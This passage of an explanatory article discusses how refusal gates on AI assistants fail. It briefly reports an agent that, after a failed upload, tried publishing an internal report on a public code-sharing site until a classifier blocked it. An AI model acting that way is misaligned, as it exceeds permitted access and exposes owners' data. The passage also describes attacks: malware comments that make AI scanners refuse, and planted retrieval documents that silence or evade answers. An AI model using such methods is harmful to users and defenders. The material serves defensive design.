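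Only the last row counts correct results that the gate withheld. Without the gate, the three versions made 21, 23 and 28 correct decisions on benign requests, and the gate withheld 19%, 4% and none of these. The refusal rate of 45.8% therefore overstates the damage the gate does by itself. Users would still find the Qwen version frustrating, because it completed only 17 of 48 benign requests with the gate and 21 without it. In 20 of the Qwen version's 22 refusals, the gate flagged an item marked mandatory without an obligation word, which the researchers attribute to the model's tendency to list preferences as requirements. A model that read requests more accurately should trigger fewer refusals.

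The gate let through no unsafe decisions, and its refusal rate alone doesn't explain this. Chen and colleagues calculate that a gate that refused benign requests equally often, but at random, would have let through about 10, 20 and 27 unsafe decisions.

They nevertheless call the zero an "in-distribution upper bound on the benefit". The attacks used three fixed templates, and the gate's list of suspicious phrases came partly from those same templates. Nobody reworded an attack to get around the list. Other attacks may succeed more often. The test may also understate how often the gate refuses benign requests, because none of those it included contained forwarded text, such as a colleague's email, which the gate would treat as untrusted.

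### When a refusal lets the attacker through

Refusing was safe in that system because no decision meant no access and no payment. In other systems, work goes ahead unless a check stops it.

In September 2026 the security company ESET reported on a malicious script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment that had no effect on how it ran but made a request of a kind that language models normally decline. According to ESET, the attackers wanted an AI scanner to refuse and stop reading before it reached the malicious code. ESET does not report whether any scanner did so. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* describes the same tactic in other malware.

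If a company blocks only the files its scanner labels malicious, a file that makes the scanner refuse gets through. ESET advises companies to find out what each AI tool inspects and what happens when it refuses or can't finish. No model should have sole authority to declare code safe, and a missing output should trigger further checks.

The same mistake is easy to build into a response gate. In one version of Chen and colleagues' system, a language model checked the final decision, and the code treated an unreadable verdict as approval. A gate should record "not checked" separately from "checked and acceptable", and hold back any unchecked answer. But an attacker who can make the checker refuse can then use that rule to hold up a legitimate answer.

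### Documents that silence an assistant

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that a single planted document can make a retrieval system decline to answer a chosen question. They tested six open models with up to 13 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of two collections. Each prompt had room for five passages, so the planted one normally appeared with four ordinary ones. Their main method blocked answers to between 28% and 73% of the questions that the system had answered before the document was planted, depending on the model, the retriever and the kind of refusal.

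Such refusals are harder to notice than wrong answers, because models often decline and a refusal contains no claim to check. Cautious models may be more vulnerable, though the evidence comes from only three small models. Of these, Llama-2-7B was the easiest to make refuse, and a safety benchmark ranked it the most trustworthy. Documents made for the small models caused larger ones to refuse at most 13% of the time. Retrieving ten passages instead of three reduced the attack's success rate from 72% to 26% on Vicuna-7B, but only from 60% to 51% on Llama-2-7B. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

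*Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) provoked refusals by planting texts that triggered the model's own safety rules. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) instead planted documents that led models to write fluent replies that discussed the subject without answering the question. This worked more than 79% of the time, with open refusals below 15%, as scored by another language model. A shop that monitored only its refusal rate would miss replies such as "Return periods can vary". A support check would also let that sentence through if a planted page contained it. The engineers could detect the problem by regularly asking the assistant about the return period and checking that it answers 30 days, but they would have to do this for every question an attacker might target.

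An attacker can also make the gate withhold an answer. In the earlier vote on whether a wool jumper can go in the dryer, "no" led by 5, and a gate that allows for two replaced pages needs a lead of more than 4. If an attacker changes one "no" page to "yes", the lead falls to 3 and the customer gets no answer, although the guarantee still holds because "no" is still the winner. Similarly, if a gate abstains whenever its sources conflict, anyone who gets a page listing a 90-day return period into the search results can stop the shop's assistant from answering questions about that period.

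### Answering from the remaining evidence

A gate can often drop only the suspect passage and still let the model answer. It should remove as little as possible, since the filter that discarded whole documents in He and colleagues' comparison prevented the agent from completing most of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. *GuardRAG* (2026) presents a defence that retrieves ten passages instead of five and filters them. Its evaluation counts both the planted documents caught and the benign ones removed by mistake. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that defences that discard many documents can reduce attack success, but they also substantially reduce performance on questions that depend on retrieval.

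For questions about its own policies, the shop can fall back on the manual alone. Staff would still have to handle questions the manual doesn't cover, such as one about gift cards.

The gate also has to check any fallback the agent chooses for itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to try other routes after a user denies permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the second attempt.

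### Asking a person who has stopped reading

Asking the user avoids both a refusal and a risky release, provided the user considers the question. To test whether users do, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding sessions with regular permission prompts. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

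Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people with more to lose might be more careful. But other studies also find that people stop paying attention. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A gate that treated their past approvals as preferences would be learning partly from fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

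A gate should ask for approval in fewer cases when the person approving is careless. Suppose a question costs the shop's manager $1, blocking a genuine payment costs $20, and approving a fraudulent one costs $500. If the manager always answers correctly, asking is the cheapest choice when the probability that the payment is genuine is between 0.05 and 0.998. If the manager approves every genuine payment but catches only 13.6% of fraudulent ones, that range shrinks to between about 0.96 and 0.985. Below about 0.96, the gate should block the payment without asking, because the manager would approve too many fraudulent ones.

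Asking users fewer, more informative questions may help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't prove that they notice more dangers. The approval request also needs to include the right facts, which may not be in the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. The manager can't judge an unfamiliar account number by looking at it, but could if a note said that it differs from the one on last month's electricity bill.

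### Explaining the refusal

A refusal does less harm if the user or the agent can correct the problem. Chen and colleagues' gate returns the codes of the checks that failed. Anthropic's classifier gives the agent a reason for each block, so a mistaken block usually delays the agent by only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the case to a person.

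Attackers can also read explanations for refusals. Shafran and colleagues needed only the system's visible replies to develop their documents, and a detailed explanation reveals more than a plain refusal. It may reveal which check failed or which source the gate treats as trusted, or confirm that a private record exists.

The shop can limit this by telling customers what to do next and logging the check's name and score for the engineers. Telling a customer that the manual doesn't cover gift cards reveals little, because any customer is allowed to see the returns policy. A refusal from an injection detector is harder to explain safely. A customer who innocently pastes in a suspicious email may get only a general message and a way to reach the staff, who can read the log.
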